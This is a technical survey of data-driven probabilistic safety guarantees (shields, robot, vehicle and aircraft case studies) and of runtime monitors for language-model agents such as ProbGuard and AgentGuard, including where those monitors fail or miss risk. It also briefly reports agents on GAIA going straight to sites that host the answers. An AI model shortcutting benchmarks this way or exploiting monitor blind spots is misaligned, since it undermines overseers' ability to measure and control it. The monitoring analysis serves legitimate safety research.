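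With little data, even the safest action can appear too risky. In a version of Pac-Man where moves sometimes go wrong, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues couldn't build a shield from their smallest samples, even with a risk limit of 50%. Galesloot and colleagues avoid this problem with the same fallback rule as Brorholt and colleagues, which allows the actions nearly as safe as the safest one. This lets the agent continue, but the limit no longer holds.

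Galesloot and colleagues probably relied heavily on the fallback rule in their own version of Pac-Man, which has about 118,000 states and a limit of 1%. Even if the whole 10% error allowance went to a single transition, estimating its probability to within one percentage point with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 15,000 observations. In the August study, the robust shield used the fallback rule most of the time until its first update, after 1,000 episodes. After that, it rarely used the rule except in the aircraft environment, where it had to learn how another plane moves.

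Galesloot and colleagues took two algorithms that improve on an earlier policy and compared each with a shielded version. Even shields built from small logs generally increased reward, both on average and in the worst 10 of 1,000 repetitions. In Pac-Man, the worst 10 shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. On Frozen Lake, small logs led to shielded policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions usually performed about equally well.

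In these experiments, Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety indirectly, from the average reward. Unsafe states carry a penalty, so a negative average shows that a policy sometimes enters them, but a policy with a positive average may also enter them if other rewards outweigh the penalty. They had the true MDP for each benchmark, so they could have used a model checker to compute the probability of entering an unsafe state.

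A more permissive shield didn't always improve performance. In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the earlier policy received less reward as the log grew. The larger log narrowed the intervals, so more actions met the fixed limit and the shield stopped blocking some of the earlier policy's poor choices.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested a shield that uses point estimates and ignores sampling error. It often earned high rewards, but it frequently broke the safety limit with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met the limit in the experiments, and their rewards approached those of a shield given the true probabilities as the samples grew. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, or 45 over the three repetitions. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show only, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below 6.4%. One of the requirements set a limit of 1%, so the main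 evidence for safety at that level is the theorem.

### Safety while collecting the first data

A shield that needs data can't offer much protection while the agent is still collecting that data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, where accidents do no harm and they can sample dangerous states as often as they like. They took up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. For the Pac-Man model, that would be more than 90 million samples for each available action. Few real robots could collect that much data. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator, unless its probabilities match those of the real environment.

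Using a log from an earlier policy avoids the risk of collecting new data, but the log covers only what that policy did. Actions the policy seldom tried have wide intervals, so a robust shield will probably block them even if they are safe.

Brorholt and colleagues studied an agent that collects its data while it trains. They compared their robust shield, which assumes the worst case, with an optimistic one that assumes the best. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action, while the optimistic one allows it until the data show that its risk exceeds the limit.

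The robust shield didn't always lead to a safer final policy. In the aircraft environment, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The intervals along that route became narrow, so the route appeared safer than less familiar ones. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed. Point estimates also caused problems in an environment where an ant has to get around a predator. An agent whose shield used them hardly ever left the area around its starting point.

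The number of accidents needed to measure a risk depends mainly on the precision required. Estimating a small risk to within half its value at 95% confidence takes about 15 accidents, whether the risk is 1% or one in a million. That many accidents is acceptable in a video game but not on a road. Showing that a risk is below a limit can take millions of runs, but there may be no accidents in them if the true risk is far below the limit.

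A model can reduce this burden by using events that are more common than accidents. Developers can watch the software agent's normal work to learn how often it slips, since a slip does no damage by itself. They can test repairs on a copy of the system where mistakes have no consequences. The model combines the two results into an estimate of the risk in real use.

### Errors that more data does not correct

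Suppose harm occurs only when all six of a system's safeguards fail. Engineers test each safeguard separately 1,000 times, and each fails 100 times. After allowing for sampling error, they can be 95% confident that all six failure probabilities are at most 0.128. Multiplying these bounds gives a risk of harm of at most 4.5 in a million. To support the same bound by testing the whole system, they would need almost 670,000 runs without harm. Combining the results this way is valid only if the model's states contain everything that affects whether the safeguards fail.

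The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a power cut disables all six in one run out of a thousand, the true risk is more than 200 times the bound. Tests of the individual safeguards would give almost the same results, because the power cut adds only about one failure per thousand tests. The model has no state for a power cut, and more tests of the same kind would narrow the intervals without correcting that omission. The stated confidence covers only sampling error.

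Tests of the whole system can reveal such mistakes. In 5,000 complete runs, power cuts would cause about five accidents on average, whereas under the model practically none would occur. If power cuts happened only once in a million runs, however, 5,000 runs would almost certainly include none, and the tests would not reveal the mistake.

A change in the environment also invalidates the intervals. If the software agent starts to receive harder jobs, its probability of a slip on a fast step might rise from 0.10 to 0.20. The risk for an agent that always goes fast and repairs would then be 2.8%, above the worst case of 1.66% computed from the earlier data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* reports that linearly updating intervals can adapt to a changing environment, but the agent must first act in the changed environment to collect new data.

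Changes that have happened before are easier to prepare for. Parker describes models in which some parameters, such as how reliably a pilot responds to warnings, vary from one deployment to the next. Engineers collect data from many deployments and compute a policy with a PAC guarantee, which limits the probability that the policy will perform worse than a stated level in a new deployment drawn from the same distribution. If the data come only from experienced pilots, the guarantee doesn't extend to trainees.

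## Evidence from robots, vehicles and aircraft

A probability computed from data is a prediction that can be tested by observing a machine in operation. Researchers have run controllers computed by model checkers on service robots and an underwater vehicle. They have also used similar models to plan drone missions and to check a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Only the underwater study compares field results with simulated ones, and it includes just one field run per controller.

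### Service robots in offices and a care home

The European research project STRANDS built mobile robots to work for weeks without an engineer present. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes four deployments, two in offices and two in a large care home in Vienna. The office robots checked whether fire exits were open and looked for unusual events. The care-home robots guided visitors, displayed the daily menu and took part in walking therapy.

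The engineers drew a map of places joined by paths. In the resulting MDP, a state includes the robot's location and an action is an attempt to follow a path. The robot logged whether each attempt succeeded and how long it took. A program used these logs to estimate each path's success probability and travel time for the hour when the robot would set out.

In *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) write each of the robots' tasks as a formula in co-safe LTL, the part of LTL for tasks that a robot can complete in a finite number of steps. An extension of PRISM then finds the policies most likely to complete the task. From these, it chooses those that complete as much as possible when the whole task is impossible, and then the fastest. Speed has to come last, because otherwise the best policy might be to make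 the task impossible as quickly as possible.

In a simulated example, the robot has to visit three rooms without stopping where it would block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. The direct path leads to the forbidden spot with probability 0.2, so the policy is to take a detour, which gives a success probability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Using the direct path once would lower this to 0.583.

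The largest real site covered more than 2,000 square metres and had four doors that people had to hold open for the robot. For a delivery task there, the MDP had 10,976 states, and the robot's software built and solved it in under seven seconds. Lacerda and colleagues don't report the computed probability that a delivery would succeed or the share of deliveries that did.

Hawes and colleagues report how long the robots ran before failing beyond recovery or needing unplanned help from an expert.

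| Deployment | Distance | Tasks completed | Runs | Longest run | Share of permitted time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 27.9 km | 1,985 | 18 | 7 days | 39% |
| Office, 2014 | 20.6 km | 963 | 18 | 7 days | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 23.4 km | 865 | 5 | 15 days | 54% |
| Office, 2015 | 44.3 km | 4,631 | 2 | 28 days | 51% |

The average run lasted 1.2 days in 2014 and 8.9 days in 2015. Hawes and colleagues attribute most of the 2014 failures to fragile software, which they then fixed, so the improvement is not evidence for the MDP. None of the seven runs in 2015 ended because of something the MDP was designed to predict. One ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's software, and four because of other hardware or software faults. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

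Navigation often went wrong without ending a run. In 2015 the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from being stuck or bumping into something, and 39% succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if no new failure followed within a minute or a metre. For robots stuck on carpet, only 16 of 263 attempts succeeded. After a bump, the robot had to ask somebody nearby to push it clear, so even runs classed as autonomous depended on human help.

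Learning from these failures should help a robot avoid places where it gets stuck. But Hawes and colleagues didn't compare a robot that used the learned model with one that lacked it, and they don't report predicted success rates beside observed ones. Comparing predicted and observed rates matters because, as Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues point out in *Now or later?*, a robot's plan can only be as good as its predictions. The project's logs would have suited this comparison well, because they recorded the outcome of every attempt.

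### An underwater vehicle in Loch Ness

Sensors on the seabed can't easily send their data ashore, so someone has to collect it. *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues, 2022) describes a small autonomous vehicle programmed to collect data from five sensors in Loch Ness. The vehicle had 75 minutes, with no advance information about how much data each sensor held, and it could estimate its own position only roughly. Without outside signals, the position error of such vehicles can reach 10% to 30% of the distance travelled.

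Budd and colleagues defined each underwater location by the sensors the vehicle can communicate with there. If the expected sensors respond, the vehicle has arrived. If it gets lost, it surfaces and gets a satellite fix. The transition probabilities came from repeated runs of a navigation simulator and from a model of the acoustic modems that the modems' developers supplied.

The specification was to maximise the expected value of the data collected within the time limit, with recordings of rare events worth five times as much per byte as routine measurements. PRISM solved the MDP before the mission, and the vehicle carried the policy as a lookup table of about one gigabyte. The policy is optimal for the model, but the specification set no limit on the probability of losing the vehicle.

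The researchers compared the policy with a fixed tour that spent equal time at every sensor.

| Controller | Score in the loch (one run) | Mean of 20 simulated runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from PRISM | 8,860 | 7,939 | 800 |
| Fixed tour | 5,256 | 5,527 | 1,454 |

Both field scores are close to the simulated averages, but this is not an independent test because Budd and colleagues had tuned the simulators to match conditions during the trial. The gap between the two field runs is about twice what the simulated variation would typically produce by chance, so the policy was probably better than the fixed tour in these conditions. One run is not enough to estimate how often the policy would fail.

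### Acting on a belief

The standard model for a vehicle whose position is uncertain is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The controller chooses actions using a belief, which gives each state a probability based on all the actions and observations so far. After each action, the controller uses the transition probabilities to predict how likely each state is now. It then multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability of getting the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to add up to one.

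Treating each belief as a state turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP, though it can have infinitely many states. If runs have no time limit, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. With a limit on the number of steps, the question is decidable, but the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially. Tools therefore compute bounds from a finite selection of beliefs or search only for controllers with little memory. Such a search can find a good controller but can't prove that no better one exists.

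Budd and colleagues avoided POMDPs because POMDP methods that scale well usually compute the plan during the mission, and their vehicle had little computing power. They instead defined the vehicle's location by which sensors respond, which made the state observable but ignored the vehicle's exact position.

### Planning a drone's search

*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, by Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, avoids a general POMDP in another way. A drone searches a grid for hidden objects and takes them to a depot. PRISM's prototype for POMDPs couldn't handle the problem, so the paper uses an MDP that records which cells the drone has searched and how many objects remain. Since every arrangement of objects is equally likely at the start, these records determine the drone's belief about where the remaining objects are. For example, with two objects in 12 unsearched cells,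 each cell contains one with probability 2/12. If the next cell is empty, the probability for each of the others rises to 2/11.

The method is exact but takes a lot of computation. With two objects, enlarging the grid from 4×4 to 6×4 cells raised the number of states from about 861,000 to 150 million, and PRISM took more than eight minutes to find the fastest search.

In a simpler task, the drone follows a fixed search path and the controller chooses only when to recharge. The model is based on a real quadrotor in a laboratory at the University of Glasgow, with action times taken from detailed simulations. PRISM generated a controller to minimise the expected mission time. For one arrangement of base, depot and objects, the expected time was 138.0 time units, compared with 285.8 for a controller that recharges only when the battery runs low. The probability of completing the mission rose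 from 0.949 to 0.975. The improvement came from recharging whenever the drone was near its base.

Giaquinta and colleagues calculated both success probabilities from a model and report no success rate from actual flights to compare them with. The calculations show that one controller is better than the other if the simulated timings are right, but not that a real drone would complete 97.5% of its missions.

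### Checking a collision-avoidance system

Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its rules assume that pilots respond in a standard way after five seconds. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of those from TCAS.

The replacement, ACAS X, uses an MDP that includes variation in how pilots respond. The MDP described in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) assigns a large penalty to near-collisions and small penalties to alerts and changes of advice. Solving the MDP, which can have up to 10 million states, takes about ten minutes and produces a 300-megabyte table of expected penalties. In flight, the system estimates a probability distribution over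 the aircraft's positions and speeds once a second and uses it to look up the best advice. ACAS X therefore acts on a belief, but its table comes from an MDP that assumes the state is known. This kind of controller is quick to compute, but it places no value on actions that would reduce uncertainty about the state.

Minimising expected cost doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, so the risk has to be calculated separately. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) does this for an earlier published version of the system. The model starts 40 seconds before two aircraft would be at the same point on the map. Its state contains the height difference, both climb rates, the latest advice and whether the pilot is following it. A near-collision means the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when their paths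 cross.

In each second after a normal-strength instruction, the pilot starts to follow it with probability 1/6. The average delay is therefore five seconds, the delay that TCAS assumes, but 16% of pilots would still not have started to follow the instruction after ten seconds. The probabilities for pilots and aircraft movements come from the published ACAS X model.

| PCTL query | Highest probability from any starting state |
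|---|---|
| Near-collision | 0.0692% |
| Near-collision, given that the pilot always reacts at once | 0.0000023% |
| The system gives no advice although the risk of a near-collision exceeds 10% | 0.3% |

Delayed reactions raise the highest risk by a factor of about 30,000, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions about pilots. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou didn't recalculate it with other reaction probabilities, but they varied the grid used to approximate heights and speeds. Finer grids gave lower risks, which suggests that the coarse grid overstates the danger, but there is no proof that it does, as there is for Bacci and Parker's abstraction.

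Von Essen and Giannakopoulou noticed in a plot of the controller's advice that, because of the costs, the system may give no advice when a near-collision is only seconds away and almost unavoidable. This could mislead the pilot, but their follow-up query, in the bottom row, shows that such situations are rare.

Both papers describe a system still in development, and neither compares the computed risk with a rate observed in service. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite simulations based on recorded radar data and mention a flight test planned for 2013. In *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues caution that existing validation methods account only to a limited extent for sensor noise and differences between pilots.

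### People and other vehicles as players

ACAS X treats the pilot and the other aircraft as sources of random events. A stochastic game instead treats them as players who make their own choices. In the turn-based version, which Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, describes as the simplest, each state belongs to one player. If the robot tries to avoid harm and a person is assumed to do the opposite, the probability of harm satisfies

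$$x_s = \begin{cases} \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} & \text{if the robot chooses in } s \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} & \text{if the person chooses in } s \end{cases}$$

with $x_s = 1$ in harmful states and 0 in states from which harm is impossible. Value iteration works for these equations too, and Parker reports that it scales well in practice.

The worst-case assumption can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose a robot comes up behind a person in a corridor and can either pass or wait. The person then either walks straight or turns across the robot's path, and past data suggest that 2% of people turn. The table gives the probability of a collision.

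| Robot's action | Person walks on | Person turns | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.1% | 20% | 0.50% | 20% |
| Wait | 1% | 2% | 1.02% | 2% |

The robot's best strategy is to pass in an MDP with the 2% figure built in, but to wait in a game. Waiting keeps the risk at or below 2% whatever the person does, but it is twice as risky as passing when people behave as they did in the data. Passing is better as long as fewer than 4.8% of people turn. The game is therefore useful mainly when nobody can reliably estimate the percentage of people who turn.

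Treating some people as opponents makes the model useless. If the pilot in ACAS X were modelled as an opponent, the worst case could be a pilot who ignores every instruction, and no table of advice would help.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues, in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, combine the two approaches. They start from a model, learned from experiments in a virtual environment, of how people walk along a path while avoiding obstacles and picking up objects. They use the model's probabilities where its estimates are clear, and let an opponent choose the person's next move where data are missing or the estimates conflict. The robot's guarantee therefore depends on the worst case only in those situations. However, the data don't show how people would react to a real robot.

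Games also need more computation. Giaquinta and colleagues wanted to treat the uncertain duration of the drone's actions as an opponent's choice, but the resulting models were too large for the available tools, so they removed this uncertainty from their synthesis problems. Parker notes that researchers have done much less work on games with partial observability, which would be needed to model a robot with poor sensors among people.

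### What a field record can establish

Field trials can expose events that nobody thought to simulate. Lacerda and colleagues' delivery model has states for a sender who doesn't respond and an object that nobody collects, but none for motors that don't respond to commands. The STRANDS team learned about that fault and the decorator by leaving robots in buildings for weeks. Field trials also show whether people hold doors open or push a robot clear when it asks.

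A good record is much weaker evidence that a very small probability is correct. Suppose that none of the 8,444 tasks in the STRANDS deployments had injured anyone. If the tasks were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the risk per task is below about 1 in 2,800. The calculation also assumes that the system did not change. Each fix improves the system but makes its earlier record less relevant, and the engineers rewrote much of the software between 2014 and 2015 and updated the motor firmware after the longest run.

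Confirming that ACAS X has a near-collision risk of at most 0.0692% would take about 4,300 encounters without a near-collision, all from the most dangerous starting state. Confirming the figure for pilots who always react at once would take about 130 million. Giaquinta and colleagues cite a similar estimate that self-driving vehicles would need to cover hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability.

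Field data can test the assumptions behind a small probability much sooner than the probability itself. With records of 600 instructions to climb or descend, investigators could estimate to within about three percentage points the share of pilots who are still not following the instruction after ten seconds. If that share were 30% instead of the assumed 16%, the computed risk would be unreliable even if no aircraft had ever come close to colliding.

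## Monitoring language-model agents as they run

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou took their probabilities for pilots and aircraft from a published model, but nobody has a comparable model of a language-model agent that answers customers, browses the web or edits code. A runtime monitor, which watches an agent while it acts and raises an alarm or intervenes, can instead estimate a model from the agent's own runs. At each step, the monitor uses that model to predict how likely the current run is to end in harm.

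### Why these agents are hard to model

Most methods so far start from an MDP with known states and a fixed list of actions. A language-model agent deals with websites, databases and people, and nobody can list in advance everything they might return. Its actions are just as hard to list, because an agent with a browser can open any address and one that runs code can write any program. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that compares 15 agents, includes GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, many of which require browsing the web. The tracker reports that in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. A model with a single action called "browse the web" would represent this and honest research as the same action.

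The behaviour of most language-model agents also depends on their whole history, unlike that of the memoryless policies that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb checked. Two runs can therefore reach the same situation and then diverge because of a sentence from forty steps earlier. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out that a monitor can observe a language model's outputs and a few signals such as word probabilities, but not its full reasoning state.

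### How much identical runs differ

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 questions from GAIA and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Where the developers allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word.

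Identical runs still differed, partly because the order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The order affects the rounding errors, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and therefore the rest of the run.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the fraction $\hat p$ of successful runs on each task, compute $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, and average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives scores from 0.58 to 0.84. A score of 0.84 means that between 17% and 25% of tasks had mixed results, and a score of 0.58 means that between 44% and 66% did. (The preprint's figures were lower, because an error in the formula gave every task with mixed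 results a score of zero.)

A consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one. Two of the agents that scored 0.84 for consistency solved 79.2% and 12.9% of the tasks, and the weaker one was consistent mostly because it kept failing. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

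The agents' sequences of actions also varied between runs. To compare two runs, the researchers counted the actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. On GAIA, this came to 21% of the longer run for the most consistent agent and 47% for the least consistent. The mix of actions varied less than their order.

Five runs per task are enough to show that variation is common, but too few to reveal most rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in five. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that agents may be less reliable at higher temperatures, which some need to perform best.

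### From recorded runs to a probability of staying safe

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that applies probabilistic model checking to such agents. They first posted the work in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard, then revised it for a software-engineering conference in October 2026. Their running example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works as follows:

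1. An expert defines which situations are unsafe. The requirement is never to enter one of them.
2. The expert's definition supplies a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the current situation. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is one state of an abstraction, so three predicates give at most eight states.
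3. The developers run the agent and count the transitions between these states. In the example, 31 of the 184 steps from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "in the kitchen, stove on", a probability of 16.8%.
4. Laplace smoothing adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. The expert can rule out impossible steps, such as a crashed car reaching its destination.
5. PRISM computes the probability of never entering an unsafe state from each state of the resulting Markov chain.
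6. While the agent runs, the monitor answers the predicates, looks up the probability for the current state, and intervenes if it is below a limit $\theta$.

The limit $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so $\theta = 0.9$ allows at most a 10% probability of becoming unsafe. ProbGuard can intervene by halting the run or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning identifies the rule at risk, the current state, and the transition that makes that state dangerous.

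Calling PRISM took an average of 430 milliseconds per decision. The chain doesn't change during a run, so Wang and colleagues compute all the probabilities once and store them. For chains of up to 32 states, looking one up takes less than 50 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to reply.

### Halting or warning a household agent

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature zero. The two right-hand columns compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

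| Intervention | Unsafe | Tasks completed | Fall in unsafe cases | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

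Without a monitor, the two percentages add up to 100%, so every run seems to have either become unsafe or completed its task. If so, halting at $\theta = 0.9$ stopped 94% of the runs that would have become unsafe, but also 82% of those that would have finished safely. Halting 82% of runs at random would have reduced the unsafe share to about 7%. The predictions therefore helped, but most of the improvement at this setting came from halting so many runs.

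Warnings gave a better trade-off than halting. The agent completed about as many tasks with warnings as it did under the most lenient halting rule, and it was unsafe half as often. Wang and colleagues don't report results for an agent that receives a general safety reminder at every step, so some of the benefit may have come from being reminded about safety and not from the computed probability.

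### A warning does not enforce anything

A shield replaces risky actions, so its designer can prove a limit on the risk whatever the agent proposes. ProbGuard's warning leaves the decision to the language model, which may turn off the stove, ignore the warning or misinterpret it. The software does not block the next unsafe action. In the experiment, 14.07% of cases were still unsafe, although the monitor was meant to intervene whenever the risk exceeded 10%.

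The benefit may also differ with another model or another wording of the warning. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased their tasks without changing the meaning, and the success rate of some models dropped noticeably. A warning is also text in the prompt, so its effect may be just as sensitive to wording.

The Markov chain can't predict how the agent will respond to a warning, because Wang and colleagues learn it from runs recorded beforehand and don't update it during monitoring. The chain has no state for an agent that has already been warned. If the agent is still in the same abstract state after the warning, the monitor computes the same risk as before, even if the agent has started to correct its mistake.

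Halting an agent is a form of enforcement, but it isn't always safe. If the robot halts outside the kitchen, the stove stays on. A developer needs to specify a safe way to stop, such as switching off the stove remotely, and include it in the model.

### Warnings in simulated driving

The other experiment used Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues included Apollo, which is not a language model, to show that the monitor needs only a record of states, regardless of how the agent chooses its actions.

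Some traffic rules set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. For these rules, Wang and colleagues combine the Markov chain with an automaton that counts down in steps of 0.1 seconds and enters a violation state if time runs out. This turns a requirement about order and timing into a reachability problem, as in the earlier near-error example.

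The table gives the average time in seconds between the first alarm and the violation for seven simulated scenarios. The bottom row comes from separate runs in which nothing went wrong.

| Rule broken | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop at a red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
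| Stop at a red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid collisions, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid collisions, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Stop for a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *Safe runs that raised an alarm* | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at $\theta = 0.7$, but every safe run also raised an alarm at that threshold, so the alarm did not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. At $\theta = 0.3$ there were no false alarms. Four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, and the other three came less than a second ahead. One of those three, at 0.01 seconds, was too late to be useful because computing the probability takes about 0.1 seconds.

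A limit of 0.3 also means that the monitor stays silent until the computed risk exceeds 70%. That would be an extraordinary risk for a real car, yet at $\theta = 0.7$ even the safe runs passed through states with a computed risk above 30%. The computed risks are therefore probably too high for ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues blame the strict limit and errors in the learned model. Another likely cause is that they learned the model from scenarios that other researchers designed to produce violations.

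They used the safe runs to choose the limit, so the 0% at $\theta = 0.3$ doesn't come from an independent test. Those runs covered only six kinds of situation, including lane changes and pedestrian crossings.

### Thirty runs are not enough for a guarantee

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They also calculated how many runs a PAC guarantee would need for an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence.

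| Domain | Runs used for each chain | Runs required |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 185 to 1,016 |
| Household | 30 | 530 to 100,000 |

The lowest figure, 185, is the number of runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires for estimating a single probability by counting. With 30 runs, the same formula gives an error of up to 0.25, so an estimated safety of 0.5 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, a range that contains all three limits in the driving experiment. The household figures are higher because they cover every CTL requirement at once, so they depend on the conditioning number. For driving, that number was between ten million and a hundred million, and Wang and colleagues settled for a guarantee about one requirement, which meant dropping the smoothing and treating any unobserved transition as impossible.

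Smoothing has a large effect when data are scarce. Suppose only five of the 30 runs passed through a state, and all five left it safely. If the only possible steps are staying, leaving safely and entering an unsafe state, smoothing raises the count of safe exits from five to six and the count of unsafe exits from zero to one. The computed risk is then 1/7, or 14%, however long the runs stayed there. With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor would intervene in a state that every observed run had left safely. This may explain some of the household runs that it halted unnecessarily.

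Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are too few and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data. The experiments provide some evidence that it is, but the PAC guarantee doesn't apply to any of the chains they tested.

Learning a separate chain for each task also limits where the method can be used. A household robot may cook dinner every evening, which gives its developers time to collect runs. An office assistant gets a different request nearly every time, so there are usually no earlier runs of the same task to learn from.

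Pooling different tasks into one chain can also give wrong predictions of how often an agent succeeds repeatedly at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of all runs. If every attempt at every task independently has a 50% chance of success, five attempts at a task all succeed about 3% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, all five succeed 50% of the time. A pooled chain predicts 3% in both cases. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using the gap between predicted and observed repeat success to detect hidden differences between tasks.

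### When the current state leaves out too much

The Markov assumption, that the next step depends only on the current state, can fail with the stove predicates. They record whether the robot has been away for ten minutes, but don't distinguish one minute away from nine.

Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen once per run with the stove on, and the monitor checks once a minute. In 95% of runs the robot is back by the next check, and in the other 5% it stays away until it breaks the rule. The chain has a single state for "away for less than ten minutes". From that state, 5% of runs end unsafely, so the computed risk is 5% the whole time the robot is away. But a robot that is still away at the second check is certain to break the rule. With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor would never intervene, and more data would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

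Adding a predicate for "away for more than a minute" would solve this. But each new predicate can double the number of states, which leaves fewer runs for each state. For a language-model agent, it is also hard to know which predicate is missing. The relevant difference might be an instruction the user gave at the start, a mistaken note the agent wrote to itself, or a tool result it misread. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as the main threat to their results and note that the PAC guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor abstraction.

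Developers can test for some of these errors. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that groups the steps of recorded runs into states and fits a Markov chain to them. It then fits a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. If the second-order chain fits better even after a penalty for its extra parameters, the program rejects the first chain. With enough data, this test would reject the stove model, because a robot that was already away at the previous check never comes back.

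The test rejected all 15 artificial data sets that came from second-order chains. A simpler check, which only compared how long successful runs took, rejected none. A chain can therefore predict completion times well and still be wrong about what the agent will do next. The second-order test can miss a longer memory, such as an instruction whose effect doesn't show in the last two states. So far the evidence comes from artificial runs, some generated from published summaries of agent behaviour, so we can't infer from it how often real language-model agents would pass.

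### Updating the model while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, September 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent runs. Developers list the states, actions and requirements in a configuration file and add a line of code that reports each step of the agent. A background program updates an MDP from the observed frequencies and regularly sends it to Storm. The results appear on a dashboard, and developers can set limits that trigger an alarm or an automatic response.

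Unlike ProbGuard's chain, an MDP separates the agent's choices from their outcomes. For an agent that repairs software, running the tests is an action, and passing, failing and timing out are its possible outcomes. Developers can therefore use an MDP to examine whether a different choice of tools would work better.

Predicting whether an agent's repair will work requires the induced Markov chain, which uses the agent's own action frequencies. Koohestani suggests using the maximum probability of success instead, which can overestimate the agent's chances. Suppose the agent searches the code 75% of the time, which leads to a successful repair with probability 0.4, and otherwise looks for similar function calls, which leads to one with probability 0.8. The maximum is 0.8, but this agent succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. The maximum is more useful for harm,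 because it bounds the risk under any choice among the actions in the model.

Continuous updating can keep the model current when the agent or its surroundings change, but plain frequency counts adapt slowly. If a step has failed in 10% of 10,000 attempts and its failure rate then doubles, the estimate after another 1,000 attempts is only about 10.9%. Koohestani mentions learning algorithms designed for changing environments, which could give recent steps more weight.

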